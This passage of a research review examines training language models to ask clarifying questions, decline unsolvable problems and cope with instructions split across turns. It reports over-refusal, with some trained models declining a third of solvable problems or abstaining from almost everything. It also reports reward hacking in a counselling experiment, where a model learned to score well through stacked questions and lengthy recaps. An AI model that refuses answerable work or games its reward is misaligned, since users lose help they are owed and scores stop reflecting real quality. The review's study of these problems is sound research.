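It's unclear from the reward how the model would learn when not to ask a question. A reply gets full marks for format only if it contains a question, and Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that they don't penalise unnecessary ones. The shorter conversations suggest that asking too many questions wasn't a serious problem here, but the training and test tasks came from the same part of MultiWOZ.

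### Agents that use tools

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compared a judge's ratings with information gain in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They trained a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, to monitor a customer service agent and decide after each tool call whether to ask the user something. Staying silent scores zero, so asking scores higher only if the reply makes the user's true goal more probable. The simulated user reveals details only in response to specific questions, because otherwise vague questions would be rewarded too.

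The researchers trained the small model on retail tasks, then tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks:

| Model that asks the questions | Retail success | Airline success | Times it stepped in per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's ratings | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

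Questions that a judge liked were just as useful in the familiar setting but harmful in the new one. The model trained on information gain raised average success across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%.

These gains are small. In the table, the airline gain over asking no questions is one or two tasks out of 50. The agent averaged only 18% even when it had the user's full instructions, so missing information wasn't its main problem.

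One of the paper's own checks is also puzzling. Success on airline tasks fell to 10.0% when the reward was the probability after the reply, without subtracting the probability before it. But training compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation, so the subtraction lowers every score by the same amount and shouldn't affect the comparison. The fall may be due to chance or to some detail of the training that the formulas leave out.

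Asking more often may not help an agent that has lost track of what it knows. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 40% of the sentences in a simulated user's replies with "[inaudible]". A prompt made the agents ask five times as often after a gap, but success rose by only 1.9 points for an untrained agent and fell by 1.2 points for a trained one. Agents listed as missing about half of the details they had already received. Practising on replies with these gaps didn't reliably help either.

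The researchers then had the agent write down, before each action, what the task needed, what was missing and how it was filling the gap. Their method, STAGPO, uses these notes to find moments in different attempts when the agent was in the same situation, and rewards the actions that led to better results. With inaudible users, a small Qwen model completed 76.8% of booking tasks, compared with 72.0% after standard reinforcement learning. This 4.8-point lead is smaller than the 6.1-point spread between three runs of a single set-up, so the experiment needs repeating.

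An agent can often check a fact itself, such as whether a file exists, instead of asking the user. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) uses an information-gain reward to train one model both to ask users about their goals and to check facts about its surroundings.

### The cost of holding back

A model trained to notice missing information can become too reluctant to answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) measured this with problems that are clear but can't be solved, such as one that asks for x² + y without defining y. The model should reply "I don't know" and say what is missing.

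They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture in which about 30% of the problems had no answer. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Reply | Problem has an answer | Problem has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
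| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

Suppose the model thinks a problem has a 30% chance of having no answer, and that it has a 40% chance of solving the problem if an answer exists. Attempting an answer earns 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 on average. Without the penalty of −1 for declining an answerable problem, declining with the right explanation would earn 0.30 on average, so the model should decline. With the penalty, declining earns 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, so the model should try.

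The researchers trained versions with different penalties:

| Version | Solvable problems answered correctly | Solvable problems declined | Unsolvable problems declined | Missing information correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

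Without a penalty, the model was best at spotting unsolvable problems but declined more than a third of the solvable ones. Liang and colleagues conclude that their final version keeps its ability to answer, and it does compared with the original model. But a version trained without any unsolvable problems got 67.5% of the solvable ones right, about 10 points more than the final version, though it declined only 4.4% of the unsolvable ones. For a model this small, learning to be cautious therefore reduced accuracy on solvable problems.

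A fixed penalty for asking questions builds one trade-off into the model. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* puts the penalty in the prompt instead. On questions from AmbigQA, the trained Gemma 2 9B asked 55% of the time when there was no penalty and 18% when the penalty was 20 points out of 100 per question. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the penalties in its prompt but no special training, asked more often as the penalty increased.

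Like double-turn preference labelling, the method avoids rewarding lucky guesses by averaging the reward over all the meanings the question could have.

### Does the skill transfer?

| Method | Teaches when to ask | Teaches what to ask | Teaches use of the reply | Tests beyond the training set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | No | Yes | Yes | New requests, profiles and role-players |
| ACT | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | None; trained separately for each task |
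| SpeakRL | Unclear | Yes | No | None |
| Abstain-R1 | When to decline | What is missing | No | Two new benchmarks |
| Deng and colleagues' method | Yes | Yes | No; a separate agent uses it | New industry and new agents |
| CIGAsk | Yes | Yes | Through the final answer | Two new question sets |
| Steerable policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | New prices |
| STAGPO | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes | Users who leave out less |

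Abstain-R1 declined to answer 40% of the unanswerable questions on one new benchmark, up from 30% for the original model, and 91% on another, up from 82%. This is evidence that the habit of declining carries over to new questions, but neither benchmark measured whether the model correctly identified what information was missing.

CIGAsk's results are harder to interpret. On two new sets of general knowledge questions, the model asked for clarification 5.6% and 9.4% of the time, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of restraint. However, the second set comes from a collection of search questions, and AmbigQA found that over half the questions in that collection had several plausible answers. The 9.4% rate could therefore mean that the model had mostly gone back to guessing.

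## Can training remove the loss when instructions arrive in pieces?

Training can remove most of the loss, at least for small models that solve school maths problems with a simulated user. One method recovered 75–100% of it in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Gains are smaller on kinds of task the training didn't cover. Also, in the usual test, a model can wait until the user has finished before answering. No published study appears to have trained a frontier model this way.

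### A model that teaches itself

A model that gets lost when instructions arrive in pieces over a conversation can usually solve the same problem when all the pieces come in one message. *Found in Conversation*, from a Stanford team that includes CollabLLM's lead author, uses a model's performance on the single message to improve its performance in the conversation.

The first stage is SFT on sharded maths conversations in which the assistant doesn't attempt a solution until it has every fact. Early on, when it can't tell what is missing, it gives a general reply. Later it asks for a specific fact. GPT-4o-mini wrote these replies, about 45% of them as questions, and a judge model removed requests for unnecessary information. Each conversation ends with a correct solution, nearly always one that the model being trained wrote when given all the pieces at once.

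Stage two works on the final answer:

1. The model in training, called the student, goes through a sharded conversation and writes its own replies until the last message arrives.
2. The original model, called the teacher, gets the same pieces as a list in one message and writes a solution.
3. Both go through that solution word by word, and each gives a probability to every possible next word.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

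The quantity that training reduces is

L = (1/n) Σ D(pₜ, qₜ)

where n is the number of words in the solution, and pₜ and qₜ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for word t. D, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart they are:

D(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

D is 0 when the teacher's and student's predictions agree completely and 0.69 when they have nothing in common. Suppose the next step in solving the problem about Josh's house is to state the profit. The teacher gives a 90% probability to the right figure and 10% to a wrong one. The student, influenced by an early guess, gives 30% to the right figure and 70% to the wrong one. D is then about 0.2, and training pushes the student towards the right figure.

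The teacher and the student have the same facts and started as the same model, so most of the difference between them comes from the conversation. The student also gets guidance on every word of the solution, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score at the end.

### How much of the loss it recovered

These are the scores on 103 maths problems, with ten conversations for each:

| Model | All pieces in one message, before training | One piece per message, before | One piece per message, after | Loss recovered |
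|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

The gains are well outside the margins of error, though the differences in recovery between models may not be. Training also lowered the smallest model's score with all the pieces in one message, from 60.2 to 52.6. The other four models' scores in that setting changed by at most 4.4 points.

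The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B with parts of the method left out:

| Training | Score with one piece per message |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7 |
| Stage one only | 55.6 |
| Both stages, earlier replies taken from a fixed set | 60.0 |
| Both stages, earlier replies written by the student | 71.7 |

In stage two, the student gained far more when it continued from its own replies. This supports the covariate shift argument that a model needs practice continuing conversations it has helped to write. Ordinary distillation from a stronger teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, lowered the 3B model's score from 39.2 to 30.7.

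Some of the gain came from answering more often. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave no answer in 22% of conversations even after it had received every fact. Training cut this to 3%, which could account for up to 19 of the 27 points it gained. For Qwen2.5 7B, fewer missing answers could account for only 4 of the 20 points gained. So premature answers were not the only problem, and for Llama they may not have been the main one.

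To adapt the trained models to other tasks, the researchers briefly fine-tuned them with SFT on final answers only, using 96–201 examples for database queries and 45–67 for tool calls. This took at most six hours of processor time per model. Scores with one piece per message rose from 25–40 to 51–82 on database queries, and from 28–45 to 66–89 on tool calls. Part of the gain came from learning the required format. Phi-4 reached 89 on tool calls, well above the 67 it had originally scored with all the pieces in one message. A fairer comparison would teach the format to the original models too.

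Instructions alone worked much less well. Telling models not to answer until the user had given every value raised the scores of the two largest models by about 7 points, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7 to 31.3.

### Rewarding accuracy and abstention

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* uses reinforcement learning on whole conversations. In 90% of the multi-message practice conversations, the user supplies every piece of the problem and the model earns a point for a correct final answer. In the other 10%, the user withholds some pieces and the model earns a point for replying "Abstain". Training starts with complete problems and moves on to problems split into two pieces. The number of pieces then rises by one, up to five, each time the average reward reaches 80% of its level on complete problems.

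Before training, Qwen3-8B's score with one piece per message was 63% of its score with all the pieces in one message, averaged over four tasks. Training raised this to 75%. The model also recognised that a task was still incomplete 73% of the time, up from 34%. SFT on replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro left the score ratio at 63%.

The balance between the two rewards matters a great deal, as these results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B show:

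| Practice conversations with pieces withheld | Share of one-message score kept | Incomplete tasks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 59% | 23% |
| None | 64% | 17% |
| 10% | 72% | 68% |
| 30% | 63% | 73% |
| 50% | 27% | 93% |

When training withheld no pieces, the model got better at combining them but worse at recognising when some were missing. So a reward based on the end of the conversation doesn't necessarily discourage guessing. When pieces were withheld half the time, the model learned to abstain from almost everything, because abstaining is much easier than solving the problem.

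### Single-turn anchors

Abstaining can't help when a user describes a complete problem, gets an answer and then corrects a mistake in the description. Chen and colleagues therefore target what they call contextual inertia, the tendency to stick to earlier reasoning. They collect conversations in which the model did worse than it does with all the information in one message, and train only its last reply. The reward is

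R = V + (1/G) × (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

V is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the anchor. Each π is the probability that the original model, given all the correct information in one message, would assign to the next word of the reply. The geometric mean of these probabilities is high if the reply resembles what the original model would have written. Dividing by G, the number of replies the model tries for each conversation, keeps the anchor small compared with V.

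The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths conversations only:

| Training | Maths in pieces | Maths with corrections | Python functions in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 66.9 | 31.2 |
| Reward for right answers only | 80.3 | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| With the anchor | 85.7 | 82.2 | 35.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on these conversations produced most of the improvement. The anchor added 5 points when maths problems came in pieces and nothing when the user made corrections. It may be more useful for tasks without an answer key, since training on the anchor alone worked about as well as the full method.

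Chen and colleagues also tested CollabLLM on maths problems given in pieces. It scored 43.3, compared with 44.3 for the original Llama 3.1 8B and 65.4 for the same Llama model trained with anchors. CollabLLM did no better than the original, possibly because asking questions gains little when the user will supply the facts anyway.

*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends self-teaching to the replies before the final answer. When correcting one of these replies, the teacher receives the user's messages so far but none of the assistant's. Qwen2.5-7B's average over four tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.1, and 4.5 points of that gain depended on correcting the earlier replies. With the same 100 training steps, single-turn anchors reached 57.6 and SFT reached 53.0. The short training may have limited the anchors' gain, because they improved maths scores much more in Chen and colleagues' own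 experiment.

All four methods have results for Qwen2.5-7B on maths. The table gives its score with one piece per message as a share of its score with everything in one message:

| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage self-teaching | 69% | 95% |
| Accuracy and abstention rewards | 73% | 95% |
| Single-turn anchors | 73% | 100% |
| MAIGO | 79% | 91% |

The tests differ too much to rank the results, but the agreement between four teams is good evidence that training can remove most of the loss on maths. The loss is harder to remove on other tasks. After training with anchors on maths alone, the same model kept 69% of its one-message score on tool calls and database queries, and 60% on coding.

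### Changing the context instead of the model

Other methods change what the model reads without changing the model, as the mediator that rewrites the conversation does. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) tracks how uncertain the model is about each next word. If its average uncertainty rises sharply from one reply to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages as one request and answers it in a fresh conversation. GPT-4.1's score rose from 46 to 96 on database queries and from 71 to 92 on maths. The researchers took the lower figures from Laban and Hayashi's paper, so differences between the two set-ups may explain some of the gain.

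*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) labels each of the user's messages with a relevance score before the final answer. With these labels, average scores for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B rose by 10 to 18 points. The labels can be odd; the paper's worked example marks the user's actual question "uncertain". The method also requires knowing which message is the last.

How much a cleaner context helps depends on the model and the task. When Zheng and colleagues deleted all of Qwen2.5-7B's earlier replies, its score rose from 17 to 54 on tool calls but only from 38 to 43 on database queries. Li and colleagues found a much smaller average benefit across five other models. Handa and Azad found that repeating the user's earlier messages nearly closed the gap for assistants that use search, but only with some search methods.

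### Waiting costs nothing in the test

The main weakness of this evidence is that the simulated user in Laban and Hayashi's test supplies the next piece of the instruction whatever the assistant says. An assistant could reply "Go on" to every message and still receive the complete instruction, without making any wrong guesses that could mislead it later.

One result from *Found in Conversation* shows that the test depends little on good questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.7 after training on replies that often asked for the specific missing fact, and 70.1 after training on its own holding replies, which were less helpful to the user.

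The difference could be large with a real person. Someone who asks how much profit Josh made and gets "Go on" in reply may not know what else to say. A request for the purchase price, the repair costs and the new value could get all the missing facts in one message. A better test would count the user's messages and withhold some facts until the assistant asked for them. It could also include tasks that are fully specified before the last message, as Kamiński and colleagues' benchmark does, and penalise an assistant that keeps waiting.

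The results on corrections partly answer the objection, because in that test the assistant has to reply to a problem that looks complete. *Found in Conversation* also tested conversations in which the user gave false values and corrected them later. The trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5%, compared with 71.0% on the same problems without the false values. But the test had only 20 problems, and a model that waited for the corrections would still have done well.

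*Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes one fact from a maths problem and supplies it only if the model reports that something is missing, so waiting doesn't help. The reward for noticing halves with each turn of delay, and the model loses points for asking about a complete problem. This training raised Qwen2.5-3B's success rate on incomplete problems from 21% to 74%, compared with 63% after supervised fine-tuning and 55% with a prompt warning that facts might be missing. This is better evidence that training can teach a model to stop and ask. However, the model asks by writing "insufficient information", so the test measures whether it notices a gap more than whether it can ask a good question.

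### Would it work on frontier models?

The largest model trained in these studies has 14 billion parameters. Some studies also tested commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none trained them. Self-teaching might well work on a frontier model, since it needs no stronger teacher and such models do very well when they get all the instructions at once. Developers may already use something similar. GPT-5.6 Luna loses less performance than GPT-4o when instructions come in pieces, but no public evidence links the improvement to this kind of training.

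### What success says about the cause

Self-teaching works because the model could already solve most of the problems, and training made it use that ability in conversation. Its success doesn't show that preference training caused the failure. *Found in Conversation* says that rewards for the immediate reply reinforce premature answers, but its experiments start with finished assistants. Self-teaching could also work if the cause were SFT or a lack of practice with long conversations.

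Chen and colleagues' training scored only the last reply in each conversation, but it still removed nearly all of the loss on maths. Scoring single replies therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning to combine facts from several messages, as long as it practises on conversations that require it. Such scoring may still discourage questions earlier in the conversation.

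## Do the measured gains carry over to real conversations?

Some of the gains probably carry over, but few experiments have tested this with real people. Most of the gains were measured in conversations with simulated users, who tend to be politer, wordier and more forthcoming than real people. In the small experiments with real people, training an assistant to ask better questions usually helped, though sometimes only slightly.

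An assistant that is good at clarifying asks when a question will help, asks about the right thing, uses the reply, and then stops asking. Most tests measure only some of these skills, and a large gain in one can make little difference to the user.

### Learning to ask without learning to answer

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, measured whether a model chose to ask a clarifying question separately from how well it then answered. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two small models on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about company accounts. In one conversation, a user asks for net sales from "cream and other", and the model should ask which year, because the table covers two years. GPT-4o played the user when a model asked a question and judged the final answers.

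| Result | Llama 3 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked when the question was ambiguous | 0.3% | 68.1% | 5.3% | 71.3% |
| Right final answer, out of the ambiguous questions it asked about | 0% | 28.4% | 0% | 18.0% |
| Right final answer, out of all ambiguous questions | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Right answer, out of the clear questions it answered directly | 31.9% | 38.0% | 23.5% | 35.7% |

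The percentages imply that the test had 320 ambiguous questions. After training, Llama asked for clarification on 218 of them but got only 62 right. The trained models still answered at least 98% of the clear questions directly, so they hadn't learned to ask about everything.

Su and Healey conclude that the main remaining problem is answering correctly after clarification. Their test doesn't quite show this, because the simulated user supplied the missing fact only if the model's question matched the one in the dataset, and otherwise replied "irrelevant". A model that asked for the year when it needed the product category would therefore fail even if it was good at using replies. The models also got fewer than 40% of the clear questions right, so they would have failed many of the ambiguous ones even with all the facts.

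More examples of clarification didn't solve the problem. Adding one synthetic exchange to each training conversation raised Llama's overall score from 34% to 38%, and adding up to nine raised it to at most 41%. Increasing the share of added exchanges that included a clarifying question from 10% to 90% made no consistent difference. Having the model practice using users' replies may work better, as it did in Chen and colleagues' ACT experiments, which also used company accounts.

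### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated and human users. They had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer service agents for an airline and a shop. Then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in both cases.

Using word lists and pattern matching, the researchers estimated how often the customers' messages had certain features:

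| Feature of the message | GPT-4o as customer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Changes approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers often begin by giving a full name, an email address and an order number, while a person might say only that they need help with a return. When things go wrong, simulated customers politely suggest another way to proceed instead of complaining as people do. The agent therefore has less to find out and fewer objections to deal with when the customer is simulated.

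Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into a score out of 100 for how closely a simulator resembled people. The best simulator scored 76, while different groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The problem wasn't easy to fix with instructions either. In a small test, a prompt based on the researchers' findings lowered GPT-5-mini's score from 71 to 65.

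Simulated users also differ from real ones in longer conversations. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked on maths problems with an AI tutor or on documents with an AI assistant. People wrote about 16 words per message to the tutor, while GPT-4o wrote nearly 90 when it played the student. CollabLLM's human users also wrote in shorter fragments than its simulated ones, changed direction unexpectedly and showed more emotion, according to the blog post *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*.

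In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had simulated users ask an assistant a multiple-choice question. The assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A real user who wanted to know the answer couldn't supply it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in 61% of cases. Training with such a user could teach an assistant to ask clarifying questions that real people can't answer.

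### What happens to the scores

Naous and colleagues built a more realistic user simulator, UserLM-8b, by training a model on about 344,000 real conversations from WildChat to predict what the user will write next. They used it to simulate users working on 65 maths and coding tasks with GPT-4o, in a set-up like Laban and Hayashi's. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

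That 17-point drop may have more than one cause. UserLM-8b revealed only about three quarters of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for the other simulators, and it often added demands, such as a name for a function. The assistant may have failed some tasks because it never received a fact it needed. Real users also leave things out, and a good clarifying question would then help more than in the usual sharded test, where the assistant can get the missing details by waiting.

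It is also uncertain how realistic UserLM-8b is outside ordinary chat. Zhou and colleagues scored it 62 out of 100 at playing a customer, below GPT-4o's 71. Its messages each contained nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers as people's did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

In the customer service tasks, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. It succeeded less often with the four simulators built specially to imitate people, including UserLM-8b, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. A lower success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is more realistic.

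The choice of simulated user can affect results more than the training being tested. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a GPT-4o agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user. By comparison, CollabLLM's gains over a simple prompt were 2 to 4 points. When *Lost in Simulation* grouped tasks by difficulty, success rates with simulated users differed from those with people in the United States by an average of about 15 points.

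A simulator that gives every assistant too high a score could still rank them correctly. Dou and colleagues tested this by comparing nine assistants' ratings in conversations with people to their ratings in conversations with simulated users. For maths tutoring, the correlation was 0.61 with an ordinary simulated user and 0.77 with one given a profile of a real person's habits, such as how thoroughly they answered questions. For documents, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.70. A simulated tutoring conversation cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for one with a person.

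Those correlations support using simulators to compare assistants broadly, but they probably overstate how well the method works. The profiles came from the same human conversations that the simulator was meant to reproduce, and no such record exists for a new user. The correlations also use averages over many conversations, which hide how much individuals differ. In 12 of 34 cases where two people worked on the same problem with the same assistant, one got the right answer and the other didn't.

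The scoring can be unrealistic, as can the simulated user. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 71% of the interactions that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. People can be wrong about this, since a customer may not notice that an agent has changed the wrong order, but they can judge better than a program whether the conversation was tiresome. GPT-5.1 was a poor substitute for them here, overrating how human the agent seemed by more than half the length of the scale. This is a reason to be cautious about gains measured by an AI judge's ratings of the conversation, such as CollabLLM's large rise in interactivity.

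### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

With coding tasks, researchers can check whether a clarifying question led to working software, but the tests may not reward asking. *TestJack* (2026) audited several coding benchmarks and found that 29 of the 113 tasks in one, DeepSWE, had underspecified prompts despite careful writing and review. It counted a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt didn't state it and most models that passed the official tests ignored it. The count therefore misses any gap that most models happened to fill correctly.

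In two of those tasks, every solution that *TestJack* examined passed the official tests but failed an additional test based on the reference solution. The agents hadn't broken any stated rule, because the prompt left out the requirement that the additional test checked. An agent that asked about it would have scored no higher on the official tests than one that guessed.

Newer benchmarks let the agent talk to a simulated user. Ambig-SWE, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, has a language model play the user in underspecified software tasks. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) starts from real, fully specified programming problems, mostly in Python, and has a simulated user discuss them with the agent. Starting from a complete specification ensures that the simulated user has the information the agent needs, but people who commission software may not have decided what they want.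 Zhou and colleagues also caution that their own findings about simulated customers may not apply to coding.

An agent can fail such a task by asking too late, as Gulati and colleagues' agents did in office work, or by using the reply poorly. Bao and colleagues' agents gained almost nothing from asking more often.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) tested a trained coding agent on 33 people with programming experience. Each person worked with agents on a real software problem, beginning with a short message. In 79% of cases, they said the trained agent asked roughly the right number of questions, but they often said GPT-5 asked too few. They also found the trained agent's questions more helpful. Some complained that it asked too many questions or generic ones, or repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail. The paper attributes participants' higher satisfaction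 with the trained agent more to better interaction than to better problem-solving, so the study is weak evidence that the questions improved the code.

### What questions cost

Questions take time to answer, and they also affect how carefully people check the result. In *Is That Clear?*, people who had answered two questions spent 55 seconds reading each response before evaluating it, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't. They also spent about 20 seconds less on the evaluation. These figures don't include the time they took to answer the questions.

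Part of the saving was probably genuine. People had less to change because the responses followed preferences they had just expressed, while the other group's responses followed randomly chosen ones. But people also reported less need to double-check. They pointed out the planted mistake in 23% of responses when it was in a part of the task the assistant had asked about, and in 37% when it was elsewhere. An assistant that asks good questions may therefore need to check its own work more carefully, particularly where its questions have made the user feel the matter is settled.

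Training can also produce questions that read badly even though they score well. In the counselling experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a model learned to write replies that scored highly with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. When one person said that irritation "kinda took over" before they could pause, the trained model recapped their week at length, listed three things to try and asked what would feel workable. An earlier message had asked only whether they had caught themselves in time.

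To prevent this, the researchers had a second model read a sample of replies every five training steps and describe any bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge model then checked every new reply for those habits, and the training reward became

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of bad habits found

Over 200 steps, the second model identified 20 habits. Several concerned questions:

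- asking two or more at once
- wrapping a question in hypothetical scenarios
- offering a menu of either/or options
- hedging the question with qualifications
- restating what the person had said at length before asking

An AI judge rated the models' conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6. The model trained without penalties peaked at 3.69 but had fallen to 3.39 by the last part of training, when the model trained with penalties scored 3.84. Two other AI judges also rated the penalised model higher, but no real patients took part.

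Stacked questions and either/or choices also appeared when the researchers trained on whole conversations. They retrained the reward model with about 15,000 extra comparisons that penalized the bad habits, but stacked questions returned. A reward for single replies can therefore encourage too many questions as well as too few, depending on what the raters like. The researchers add that a multi-part question isn't necessarily harmful, but it becomes a problem when the model asks one regardless of what the person has said.

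### Experiments with people

The most encouraging human experiment on training an assistant to ask involves pictures. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trained Qwen3-8B to ask what someone wants in an image before another model generates it. The researchers took detailed image descriptions, hid some of the details and had a simulated user answer questions about them. The reward was the share of the hidden details that the assistant recovered, which they also calculated with more weight on important details:

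share recovered = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The sums cover the hidden details, wᵢ is the importance of detail i, and cᵢ is 1 if the assistant's final description includes it and 0 if not. Suppose a request for a family having breakfast leaves out the kind of table, with a weight of 0.9, and the food, with a weight of 0.3. Those weights would make sense for a furniture catalogue. Finding out about the table recovers 75% of what is missing, and the food accounts for the other 25%. Some of the simulated users also ran out of patience, so the assistant had a reason to ask the most valuable questions first.

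The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people in 456 preregistered sessions. People wrote their own requests and decided when to stop answering. The trained model produced images that matched a reference picture significantly better than the untrained model's did, with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that training with simulated users can improve the questions an assistant asks real people. But the participants had a picture to match, so they knew the right answer to most questions. People with only a vague idea of what they want may gain less.

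Few published experiments seem to have let people use assistants trained to ask questions or collaborate in this way, and most were small. The paper on image requests mentions an earlier test of a related method with five participants. The largest experiment described so far, by Suh and colleagues, had 283 participants. In that experiment, training helped only when the simulated user had learned from real chats, which suggests that the simulator's realism affects what the assistant learns as well as how well it scores.

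The available evidence varies in how directly it bears on real use. This table puts the most direct first:

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People using differently trained assistants, as in the CollabLLM and image studies | Whether the training helps people | Assigned tasks and mostly small groups |
| Logs of real use, such as those from Claude Code and WildChat | How often assistants ask and users correct them | No record of what would have happened otherwise |
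| People judging prepared questions or responses, as in *Is That Clear?* and Darji and Lutellier's study | How questions affect satisfaction and checking | The tasks aren't the participants' own |
| Simulated users that researchers have compared with people | Roughly which assistants do better | Realism varies with the task |
| Simulated users that nobody has compared with people | Whether training changed the assistant's behaviour | The gain may depend on the simulator |
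| Fixed questions with an answer key, including many tests of ambiguity | Whether a model notices a gap | No conversation takes place |

Logs are weaker evidence than experiments because they can't show how a user would have answered a question the assistant never asked. Researchers can explore that with simulators, so they keep using them despite their faults.

A company with a popular assistant could get much better evidence by randomly assigning users to versions that differ only in how they were trained to ask clarifying questions, and letting people bring their own tasks. It would need to measure how long people spent answering questions, whether they finished what they came to do, and how often they later discovered a mistake. Satisfaction ratings alone would be misleading, since being asked questions can make people less critical.
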